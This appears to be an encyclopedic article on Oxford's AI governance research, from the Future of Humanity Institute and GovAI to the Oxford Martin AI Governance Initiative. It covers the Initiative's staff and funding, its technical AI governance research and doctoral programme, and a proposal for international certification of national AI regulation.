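# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and AI policy research at Oxford since the Future of Humanity Institute

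## From the Future of Humanity Institute to the Oxford Martin School

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a research programme at the University of Oxford on how governments and companies can limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and share its benefits. It belongs to the university's Oxford Martin School, which supports research across departments on large public problems. Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations, leads it with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning whom older sources call Michael Osborne. The School launched the Initiative in September 2023, but much of Oxford's work on the subject began earlier at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and the university closed in April 2024.

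AI governance means the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use AI, and also the study of them. It includes statutes and treaties as well as companies' own decisions, such as when a model is safe to release. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, which developed within FHI, groups most of its research under four questions: how developers can act responsibly, how governments can regulate them, what coordination between countries can achieve, and how decisions about access to computing power affect the outcome. The Initiative studies similar topics but puts more emphasis on technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that help to make, check or enforce rules on AI.

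Most of this research concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a rule for frontier models needs a test of which models it covers, and the usual candidate is compute. Compute means both the chips, servers and data centres on which developers train and run AI, and the amount of calculation these perform. Developers can count the calculation that went into a model in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Legislators can therefore write a threshold into law, and developers can tell before training whether a model will cross it. Thresholds become outdated as computing gets cheaper, so GovAI's researchers have forecast how many models will exceed various levels through 2028.

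An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The British government announced its own at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

### Governance research at FHI

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of the money paid for a few researchers for three years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough repeats the institute's lore that Bostrom happened to sit beside Martin at a donors' dinner. Bostrom wanted people who could work on questions for which no method yet existed. He freed them from teaching and, over time, from much of the pressure to publish in the usual journals.

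FHI's early research dealt with the ethics of human enhancement and with catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. Its focus gradually shifted to AI. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report and by his own description a partial one, dates the shift to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers while Bostrom was still writing it.

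FHI took up governance because safe methods are of little use if developers have reasons not to apply them. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which rival AI projects must trade safety against speed. They found that competition can push each project to rush when the winner takes everything. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, who worked on the international politics of AI, joined FHI to build a research programme on such problems. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) set out the new field's questions, including when states would step in to control AI companies and what legal tools they would use. In the same year Miles Brundage and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of an FHI workshop and covered how to forecast, prevent and mitigate attacks that use AI.

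More research soon followed. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that corrected several common beliefs about its competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the gains from advanced AI beyond the companies that own it. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, for lessons about controlling AI. The Initiative later took up the subjects of China, international control and the distribution of benefits.

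By then FHI had outgrown its first sponsor, the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg puts the school's share of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 at 60 per cent, with the rest split evenly between the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, then awarded FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and up to £13.3 million in 2018. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the second donation as the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty, which administered FHI, was now responsible for an institute of about 40 people that was larger than the faculty itself and staffed mainly by non-philosophers.

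### GovAI leaves the university

Dafoe founded GovAI within FHI in 2018. It succeeded a programme he had started at Oxford in 2017 and a research group at Yale that dated from 2016. GovAI's director has since written that it began "ten years ago", which is right only if one counts from the Yale group. GovAI became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021.

The immediate cause was that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior post. According to GovAI's announcement of its plans, the university told the group that he could not hold both appointments and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his Oxford post. The staff decided to form an independent non-profit. They said they had already considered doing so, partly because it would have much less administrative overhead, and that most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford anyway.

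Sandberg instead says that GovAI left to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions. The two accounts could both be true if the refused appointment triggered the move and the restrictions were already a reason to leave. GovAI's account deserves more weight on the trigger because the people who made the decision wrote it at the time. However, they were still negotiating with the university over which FHI staff could take part, and had little to gain from criticising it.

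When GovAI announced its independence from Oxford, a reader objected that an employee of Google's parent company would be co-leading research on how to regulate companies like Google. GovAI's staff replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stand aside from the relevant decisions. At the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was GovAI's acting director and Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role. Trager, who later worked at the Initiative, led a team on strategic modelling.

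At first the change was mainly legal. GovAI stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in that building, temporarily handled its money as its fiscal sponsor. GovAI took several more years to become fully independent. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization" and records that its UK office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London that April. GovAI, the largest group to come out of Oxford's early work on AI governance, spent $11.9 million in 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

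### How FHI closed

GovAI left the Future of Humanity Institute during a longer dispute between the institute and the Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Nobody seems to dispute those dates, but they don't explain why a faculty would stop a well-funded institute from spending its money. FHI's people blame bureaucracy. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation" and reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Much of the 2018 gift remained unspent. Jan Kulveit, who ran a COVID-19 forecasting project at the institute, was offered philanthropic money to extend his forecasts to the whole world.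 The university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had shut the institute down himself in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules began to multiply.

Some of the best evidence that FHI contributed to its problems with the university comes from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, has written that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough heard about were small: staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail where the university wanted Outlook, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised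 Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, saying he put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes a version of the point in the final report, writing "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", a line quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

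Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the two bodies valued different things. The faculty counted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute also worked on big-picture questions inside the Faculty of Philosophy, but in a more conventional academic style, and it was still there when Ough wrote. The faculty could therefore accommodate an institute of this general kind, though that alone does not settle who was to blame for the failure with FHI.

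FHI's last two years also brought scandal. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was preparing to give large sums to causes close to FHI's, lost his business in late 2022 amid a vast fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He repudiated the email, but critics and some of his own staff found the apology inadequate. The university suspended him during an investigation and cleared him in August 2023, telling him that it did not consider him a racist and judged his apology sincere.

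Some critics saw these episodes as confirming their existing view of the institute. FHI had helped to develop longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and both Bostrom and Sandberg, one of his first recruits, came from transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans with technology. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held longtermist views and turned against them, called FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* makes a similar criticism and suggests that Bankman-Fried's disgrace may have affected the university's attitude.

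That suggestion cannot explain the freeze, which came two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and more than two years before the email became public. The scandals could still have influenced the decision of late 2023. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him and has said very little else. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and thanked the researchers. The university sent Ough a statement that it regularly reviews its research structures and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. The chair of the faculty declined to comment. Most of the detailed history therefore comes from one party to the dispute, and Ough published his in *Asterisk*, a magazine funded by FHI's main funder, as his article discloses. Most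 likely, an administrative relationship had broken down by 2020, with faults on both sides, and the scandals later made a rescue harder. FHI's senior staff did try to save the institute, through talks about hiring a chief executive, leaving the university or moving to the Faculty of Physics.

### The Oxford Martin School and its new programme

The gift from Martin that established FHI also founded the James Martin 21st Century School, now called the Oxford Martin School, which houses the Initiative. The School works across the university's faculties and colleges. For each problem it chooses, it funds a team for several years, with members from whichever departments have the expertise. Robohub's undated profile, *Oxford Martin School, University of Oxford*, reports more than 30 such teams and over 300 scholars, working on subjects from food security to the governance of geoengineering.

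FHI had this arrangement in its early years, when the School funded the institute but did not run it. An initial grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and the School then gave £1.2 million for a programme on the impacts of future technology. Contracts and approvals stayed with the Faculty of Philosophy, where the trouble later arose. Sandberg remembers the School as a demanding but congenial sponsor. Under Ian Goldin, its director at the time, a team had to do good research and also answer the question "so what?". If it could, the School would help take the work to policymakers abroad. That expectation suits AI governance better than a philosophy faculty's interest in journal papers does.

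On 4 September 2023 the School announced three new programmes: the AI Governance Initiative, one on recovering metals from the fluids beneath volcanoes, and one on the law and policy of cutting carbon emissions. The Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* (2023) describes the initiative's purpose as anticipating the risks of AI and helping decision-makers write national and international regulation that reduces them while keeping the benefits. Charles Godfray, the School's director, gave the speed of recent advances in AI as the reason for the initiative. The announcement does not mention FHI.

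The School launched the Initiative seven months before FHI closed, so the School did not create it to fill a gap the closure had left. Bostrom had returned to his duties only weeks before the launch, and the faculty had not yet announced that it would let the remaining contracts lapse.

Even so, the Initiative is in some respects FHI's successor. Both drew on the Oxford Martin School at the start, and Open Philanthropy later became a major funder of both. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025) records an Open Philanthropy grant to the Initiative of about £4.25 million in March 2025. Several people also connect the two. Osborne worked on the School's future-technology programme, which FHI ran, and with Carl Frey produced the much-quoted estimate that automation could put 47 per cent of jobs at risk. Sandberg counts Osborne among the FHI staff who gave evidence to Parliament. Toby Ord,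 who wrote FHI's best-known book after *Superintelligence*, moved to the Martin School to work on AI governance. Trager's connection is through GovAI, and an OECD conference profile lists him as both co-director of the Initiative and GovAI's international governance lead.

As far as the public record shows, no team, grant or research agenda passed from FHI to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative is better understood as a new programme, in a different part of the university, that took on some of FHI's people and questions. The direct descendant of FHI's governance group is GovAI. The Initiative also has a much narrower remit than FHI, whose researchers wrote about extinction, the ethics of brain emulation and the apparent absence of alien civilisations, and saw AI as one part of humanity's long-run prospects. The Initiative studies only AI, and describes itself as one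 of the few centres in the world to research AI governance from both the technical and the policy side. Other Oxford groups also work on AI policy, including the Institute for Ethics in AI.

### What counts as influence on policy

Groups of this kind exist to affect decisions, and they often claim in their annual reports and on their websites that they do. Four kinds of evidence can support this claim: placement, convening, citation and adoption.

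Placement means that a researcher holds a post inside the body that writes the rules. Jade Leung was part of the group that launched FHI's governance programme in 2017, and by November 2025 she was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and GovAI has lent staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD. People who knew the research therefore took part in decisions, but the research itself may not have changed anything. A vice-chair is one of many drafters, and an official may have to set aside the conclusions of their own academic papers.

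Convening means that researchers bring officials and experts together or brief them. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and in November 2025 the British minister for AI spoke at an event in GovAI's London office. Such events show that officials were willing to listen, and perhaps what they heard. It is hard to trace whether they acted on it, especially because many such meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

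Citation is easier to verify, because anyone can look up the passage where an official document or speech refers to a piece of research. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in his address to the UN General Assembly in 2021. His speechwriters evidently knew the book and thought quoting it would give the speech some authority. But officials can also cite research, in a speech or a policy paper, to bolster a position they reached on other grounds.

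The strongest evidence is adoption, where a recommendation appears in an official text or decision and can be traced to the research. The recommendation must be specific enough to recognise and must predate the text or decision, and there should be a link between them, such as a footnote, a consultation response or an account from an official involved. Even then, other authors may have proposed the same thing. The field is small and its groups share staff, as Trager's two posts show, so a ministry can receive the same idea from several groups. Adoption can also go undocumented, since civil servants have no duty to record where they found an idea, so a lack of such evidence is only weak evidence that the research had no effect.

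Research groups tend to report the evidence that is easiest to collect. In its account of policy work in 2025, GovAI describes posts, secondments, briefings and events, but names no rule that a government took from its research. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* makes a stronger claim for the Initiative, crediting it with "translating research into regulation". It supports this by pointing to affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and elsewhere, which does not show that regulators adopted the research.

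## Staff, funding and the doctoral programme in technical AI governance

The Initiative's two directors come from different disciplines. Trager was a professor of political science at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he moved to Oxford. He is also a senior research fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy, according to the Initiative's *Robert Trager*. Osborne works on algorithms that draw inferences from data. According to the Initiative's *Maike Osborne*, these have helped to detect planets in distant solar systems and helped self-driving cars notice when roadworks have made a map wrong. She joined the Oxford Martin School in January 2015 as lead researcher on its programme on technology and employment. She also directs the university's doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), according to ELLIS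 Oxford's *Maike Osborne*. The centre is now one of two routes into the Initiative's own doctoral programme.

*Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024) listed five areas of research at the Initiative: the regulation of frontier AI, technical governance, international governance, China's approach to AI, and the effects of new technology on society. The Initiative published nine reports across these areas that year. In August 2026 the research menu on its website still listed frontier, international, Chinese and technical governance. It also listed a new Hardware AI Governance Lab and Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab, but no longer had a heading for social impact. The social impact group was still active in November 2025, when it started a strand on finance under Andrew Sutton, a former banker. The strand covers how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail, and how investors might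 reduce the risks of AI.

In April 2026 the Initiative's website named about 60 people. Only ten had titles that suggest a regular job: the two directors, a programme manager, a legal researcher, a lead for "AI best practices", two senior researchers and three postdoctoral researchers. The other 50 or so were doctoral students, visiting fellows, advisers and research affiliates, many of whom work mainly for someone else. Not all of the ten are employees in the ordinary sense. Osborne is a professor in another university department, and Ben Garfinkel, one of the three postdoctoral researchers, took charge of GovAI when it left the university.

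### Where the people came from

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the Initiative, is its clearest link to FHI. In 2025 he wrote a series of essays on whether developers can keep improving their models by using more compute. He concluded that the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, might soon level off, as the growth of the earlier stage of training had already begun to do. Another link is Janvi Ahuja, a new affiliate who models infectious diseases. The Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes Ahuja as a doctoral candidate at Oxford's Big Data Institute and at FHI, although FHI had closed 19 months earlier.

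Trager, Garfinkel and Miro Pluckebaum have posts at both the Initiative and GovAI. Pluckebaum helps the Initiative with strategy and research management and is a programme specialist at GovAI. GovAI also lists Sutton as an affiliate. Ben Bucknall, now a doctoral student in engineering, was a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser to the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, became a visiting fellow of the School in 2024 while he was running frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Joslyn Barnhart, another visiting fellow, also works there, so two of the six fellows on the 2026 list work for a company whose models the Initiative studies. This potential conflict of interest was more serious at GovAI in 2021, because Dafoe was to help lead it, whereas visiting fellows do not run the Initiative.

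Henry de Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, when the government changed. He led Britain's approach to AI, including the Bletchley Park summit and the creation of the AI Safety Institute, according to the Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025). By December 2024 he was a visiting fellow at the Initiative, and he later also became a senior adviser. He can tell colleagues how Downing Street made decisions about AI, and he presumably still knows many of the officials. He worked on the summit and the institute before he joined, so neither is evidence of the Initiative's influence.

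Nitarshan Rajkumar, another visiting fellow, had advised the British science secretary and co-founded the same institute. Reed Schuler, a senior adviser, worked until 2024 for John Kerry, then the American climate envoy. In the other direction, Marta Ziosi took a leading part in drafting the EU's code of practice, Leonie Koessler went on secondment to the European AI Office, and Claire Dennis joined the British institute. Of these people, only Ziosi is on the regular staff, so the Initiative's contact with governments depends much more on advisers, visitors and affiliates than on employees.

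The fourth group came from machine learning and mathematics, and it has grown fastest since 2025. Fazl Barez had arrived by March 2025 to lead work on AI safety and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He had research affiliations at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Oxford Martin School now describes him as the Initiative's technical director. He and Trager also lead the Technical Safety & Governance Lab in the Department of Engineering Science, which shares members with the Initiative. Two postdoctoral researchers joined in autumn 2025: Rivka Mitchell, whose thesis was on random graphs that change over time, and Isaac Friend, whose thesis was on cause and effect in quantum networks. Neither thesis was about AI policy, so the Initiative seems willing to hire people for their mathematical skill and teach them the policy.

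Shared staff make it hard to say which research belongs to the Initiative. The list of Trager's publications on the Initiative's website begins in July 2023, two months before the launch, and many of the later items are joint work with GovAI, think tanks and other universities. The paper that the Initiative has called "agenda-setting" had 33 authors, of whom two gave the Initiative as an affiliation and five gave GovAI. One of the two, Bucknall, did the work while he was at GovAI.

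### *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*

That paper dealt with the problem that governments had begun to write AI rules requiring tools nobody had built. Its lead authors, Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Bucknall, had already documented the problem with two colleagues in *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024). *Position* compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could actually do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. A developer can easily comply because it knows how much compute it has used, but no method existed for checking whether someone was training a large model without reporting it. Chinese rules required providers of recommendation algorithms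 to keep their output consistent with "mainstream values", although the techniques for aligning a model with chosen values were unreliable and users could get round them.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) turned such gaps into a research agenda. It defines technical AI governance as analysis and tools from engineering, mathematics or the physical sciences that support "the effective governance of AI". Such work can show that a rule is needed, for example by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can also help officials choose between rules or enforce them. The definition excludes work that directly aims to make AI systems safer or better, unless that work also supports governance. For example, a technique that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice counts as AI safety, while a way for a regulator to confirm that the company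 has switched it on counts as technical governance.

The paper sorts the problems by target and by capacity. The four targets are the things that a rule can act on: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of a system in the real world). The six capacities are the things that somebody must be able to do. Four of the capacities apply to each target separately, which gives 16 combinations, and the table has an example of each.

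| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Find illegal or harmful items in a huge dataset | Tell AI training apart from other heavy computing | Judge whether tests have missed a dangerous ability | Measure a system's effects on society |
| **Access** | Let auditors study a dataset without exposing private details | Share public computing power fairly among researchers | Let outsiders examine a model without enabling its theft | Study users' conversations without identifying them |
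| **Verification** | Prove which data a developer used | Confirm where a chip is | Prove that a model has a claimed property | Prove that the audited model is the one in use |
| **Security** | Stop attackers from extracting training data | Make chips resistant to tampering | Prevent the theft of a model | Make a model hard to modify for harmful purposes |

Assessment includes finding out what data went into a model. Verification means confirming or refuting a claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained the model on a particular dataset. The remaining two capacities apply to all the targets at once. Operationalisation means turning principles and laws into concrete technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI and its effects are developing, including its environmental impact and supply chains.

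One open problem, research question 63, is how to verify that the version of a model that a company offers to the public is the same one an auditor tested. After an auditor approves a chatbot, the company could replace the model with one that is cheaper to run or remove a safety filter, and users would still see only the chatbot's answers. The company could also make an honest update, since developers change commercial models frequently and often without notice. Giving a regulator a copy of the model would not solve the problem, because the copy might differ from the version users get, and the company would worry about theft.

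Reuel and colleagues describe a possible solution that uses enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments. An enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that can issue a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. The developer first loads its whole system into a cluster of computers with enclaves, including the model and the steps that prepare a user's input and process the model's output. The auditor tests the system there, then requests a certificate from the cluster that identifies the tested system. The certificate goes into a public registry. Later, a user who receives an answer can request a certificate from the machines that produced it. If it matches the one in the registry, the answer came from the audited system, because any change to the system would produce a different certificate.

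That strictness is also a weakness, because a user who sees a mismatch cannot tell whether the company has fixed a bug or removed a safeguard. Companies update their systems more often than auditors can repeat an audit, so an honest company might spend much of the year without a valid certificate. All testing and use would have to happen inside enclaves, which adds so much computation that the method would suit only a few critical systems. Somebody would also have to show ordinary users the result, much as a browser warns about an insecure website. It is unclear how well the arrangement would stop a dishonest auditor from copying the model.

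Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show that an answer came from the audited model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while keeping them secret. Researchers have demonstrated this in early work, but producing the proofs takes too much computation for large models. They are trying to speed up the process by using graphics processors and splitting each proof into parts.

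Neither method would improve the audit itself. When a model does not show a dangerous ability in a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt. Tests of behaviour can therefore establish only a minimum for the harm a model could do, as the authors say in their section on assessment. Even a perfect certificate would carry over whatever the auditor had missed, so the value of solving question 63 depends on the value of the audits. Bucknall has continued to work on the problem, and in autumn 2025 he was at Stanford as the guest of his co-author Sanmi Koyejo, working on ways to ensure that a proprietary model is authentic.

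The authors take no position on whether the proposals behind the problems are desirable, and they describe many of the tools as hypothetical. Some of the aims conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. Some of the tools could be abused. For example, a chip that reports on secret training runs could also report on people who are using it lawfully. The authors add that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance, much of which concerns political questions such as which countries take part in international decisions. Their caution makes the paper a more useful catalogue of unsolved problems but a less useful guide to which of them matter most.

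### The doctoral programme

The paper was addressed to technical researchers and their funders. In March 2025, six months after it appeared on the Initiative's website, Open Philanthropy granted the Initiative £4,251,555 over four years, or about £1.06 million a year, to create a technical AI governance programme. Good Ventures says the programme will support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty who want to do "technical analysis that can support the effective governance of AI", which is almost the paper's own definition. If this counts as adoption, it was by a foundation rather than a government, and it may have happened simply because funders often describe a grant in the applicant's terms.

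The Initiative runs the programme with the Department of Engineering Science. The programme aims to train people who understand both how AI systems work and how institutions govern them, a combination the Initiative believes universities have neglected. Each student belongs to Engineering Science or Computer Science and has two supervisors, one technical and one from governance, policy or law. Students also receive money for compute and can use the university's robots, chip clusters and networking equipment. The Initiative's *Why TAIG?* presents these resources as the programme's main advantage over policy institutes, where few people could run an experiment on hardware.

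Applicants can propose a project directly to one of the departments, in which case coursework is optional. They can also apply to AIMS and take a year of advanced technical courses, after which the Initiative matches them to a project, according to its *Studentship Structure*. Either way, the Initiative strongly influences what they study. Its list of the problems it considers most valuable includes the governance of computing infrastructure, auditing that protects privacy, model evaluations, technical standards, information security, and interpretability as an aid to evaluation. Most of these clearly fit the combinations in *Open Problems*. Interpretability is closer to AI safety, as is much of Barez's other research, so in practice the programme is somewhat broader than the definition it began with.

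In December 2024, before the award, the Initiative expected to fund seven doctoral students a year. In March 2025 it gave a range of four to eight. Seven started that autumn: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul. Baker had also co-written *Open Problems* and was already giving talks on how states could verify international AI agreements. Applications for 2026 have closed, but the Initiative does not appear to have announced how many students it admitted. The Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme* lists two doctoral students who were not in the 2025 group: Bucknall, who was already a student by then, and Aidan O'Gara, for whom it gives no starting date.

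The programme also tries to build a field around its students, with at least two conferences a year. In July 2025 it held a workshop in Vancouver at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main meetings for AI researchers. The workshop received 80 submissions, of which the organisers accepted 64 as posters and chose eight for short talks. Eighty submissions is a respectable number for a subject that had only recently been named, but with 80 per cent accepted, the figures indicate the size of the field more than the quality of the papers. The invited speakers included Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU's AI Office, and Cozmin Ududec, who leads research on the science of evaluations at the British AI Security Institute. Both work for bodies that need the tools the field is developing, so researchers could hear from the people who would use them.

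It is too early to judge the programme by its graduates, because a student who began a four-year studentship in autumn 2025 will finish in 2029. The Initiative expects graduates to find posts in universities, government, civil society and industry, and notes that both AI companies and regulators have sought out recent graduates with similar skills. Companies can usually pay more than regulators. If most graduates join companies, the programme will still have trained people who understand regulation, but regulators will be no better able to check what companies tell them.

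### Who pays, and whether it matters

The Open Philanthropy grant is the only large sum made public. Its annual instalment is roughly $1.4 million, about a ninth of what GovAI spent in 2025. A spring 2026 advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher at the Initiative, reproduced by Barez and Trager's TSG Lab, listed a salary of £49,119 to £58,265 a year. The instalment would cover about 20 such salaries, before overheads and with nothing left for students.

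The Oxford Martin School also supports the Initiative, though it gave no figure when it announced the programme. Its support includes offices on Broad Street, where the Initiative took on extra space in 2025, and visiting fellows brought in through the School's own scheme. In autumn 2023 it advertised for a full-time programme manager on a three-year contract. The manager was to report to both Trager and the School's head of administration and finance, and to work with the School's staff on grants, personnel and accounts, according to the University of Oxford's *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The manager was also to look for new funders, so the School evidently did not intend to pay for everything itself. FHI's contracts and approvals had gone through the Faculty of Philosophy, with the results already described. The Initiative deals with the School, which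 set it up, and the programme manager is responsible for managing that relationship.

The Initiative also receives smaller sums for particular projects. South Korea's government supported a report on digital rights that the Initiative produced with Demos, a British think tank. AIMS CDT's *Advancing Technical AI Governance and Safety* advertises a four-year studentship held jointly with the Initiative. AIMS is a training centre of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, so British taxpayers probably contribute to some students' training. The amounts given by the School and the South Korean government are not public, nor is the Initiative's total budget. It is also not public how the Open Philanthropy grant is divided between students and staff, or whether advisers such as de Zoete receive a fee. GovAI, an independent non-profit, reports its spending every year,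 which programmes inside universities do not usually do.

These gaps matter because Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy is controversial. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many people in the movement regard a catastrophe caused by AI as one of the gravest dangers the world faces. Critics say that philanthropies with this outlook steer AI policy research by choosing which questions to fund, even without interfering with anyone's findings. Officials seeking expert advice will then, they argue, mostly meet people who study extreme risks, while discrimination, working conditions and the market power of AI companies get too little attention.

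Funders and the researchers they support usually answer that they are filling a gap, because governments and companies had neglected the subject. They add that many scientists with no tie to effective altruism share the concern about severe risks, and that academics remain free to publish what they find. The Initiative made the first point at the end of 2024, when it wrote that governments, industry and philanthropy all appeared to be investing too little in technical AI governance. This was three months before the grant, so it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But its work with Reuel shows that laws already in force relied on tools that did not exist, and such tools are needed whatever one thinks about the risk of human extinction.

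There are signs that the money has affected the Initiative's choice of topics, but none that it has affected its conclusions. Good Ventures files the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant pays for engineers and computer scientists, and no grant of similar size is known to support the Initiative's lawyers or social scientists. Since the award, the technical staff has grown, a hardware laboratory has opened, and social impact has disappeared from the list of research areas. This may be coincidence, or the Initiative may have wanted these changes and looked for a funder who agreed. The critics' complaint would partly apply in either case, since a group with other plans would have had to find its money elsewhere.

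The critics' stronger claim, that such funding crowds out work on present-day harms, fits the Initiative less well. *Open Problems* discusses copyright, privacy, biased datasets and universities' shortage of computing power at length, and its authors include staff of Hugging Face and Cohere for AI, whose research interests extend far beyond catastrophic risks. The Oxford Martin School lists recent papers from the Initiative on taxing the use of AI and on unequal access to AI agents. One of the Initiative's doctoral affiliates, Luise Eder, studies how AI regulators come to agree on what counts as a risk, which is close to the critics' own question.

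A better test would be a funded student whose results were unwelcome to the funder, such as a thesis showing that a favoured method of verification was unworkable. None of the 2025 students has had time to write one yet. How free they will feel to do so depends partly on whether the Initiative has other sources of income, and outsiders cannot tell without its accounts how much it relies on a single donor. The doctoral programme must rely on one heavily. If the grant's four years run from the award, the money will end in 2029, when students who start a four-year doctorate in 2026 will still be writing their theses.

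## A proposal to certify countries' AI regulation, and the UK frontier AI bill

Before the Initiative existed, Trager was already working on how states could govern AI together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. Certified countries would restrict their trade in AI with uncertified ones. None of the paper's twelve authors listed the Initiative as an affiliation. Trager listed GovAI and the Blavatnik School, and two others worked for Microsoft.

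The proposal rests on the view that national regulation is not enough. A model is a computer file that people can copy, steal or use over the internet, so a model from a country with lax rules can do harm in a country with strict ones. A government may also keep its rules lax to give its companies an advantage, and rivals may then do the same. The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for purposes such as war or intelligence, because arms control was expected to take much longer and private companies were producing most of the leading models anyway.

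### How certification would work

A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would write minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics. The standards would start with dangers that all states want to avoid, chiefly threats to public safety. Countries could keep different rules on matters such as privacy.

The paper sketches a version in which each country would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. A model would need a licence if its training took more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act. The developer would tell the national regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training procedure, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. A data centre would need a licence if it had more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Its operator would have to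 account for every such chip it bought and refuse to sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check that a country had put the standards into law and that its regulator could enforce them. The main reason for leaving companies to national regulators is secrecy. Thorough testing of a frontier model may reveal how the developer built it, and if an international body did the testing, that knowledge could reach rival companies or governments. A national regulator would keep the knowledge within the country. It also has legal powers over the company and can act quickly when something goes wrong. Small countries that could not afford such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, but their governments would still be responsible for punishing them.

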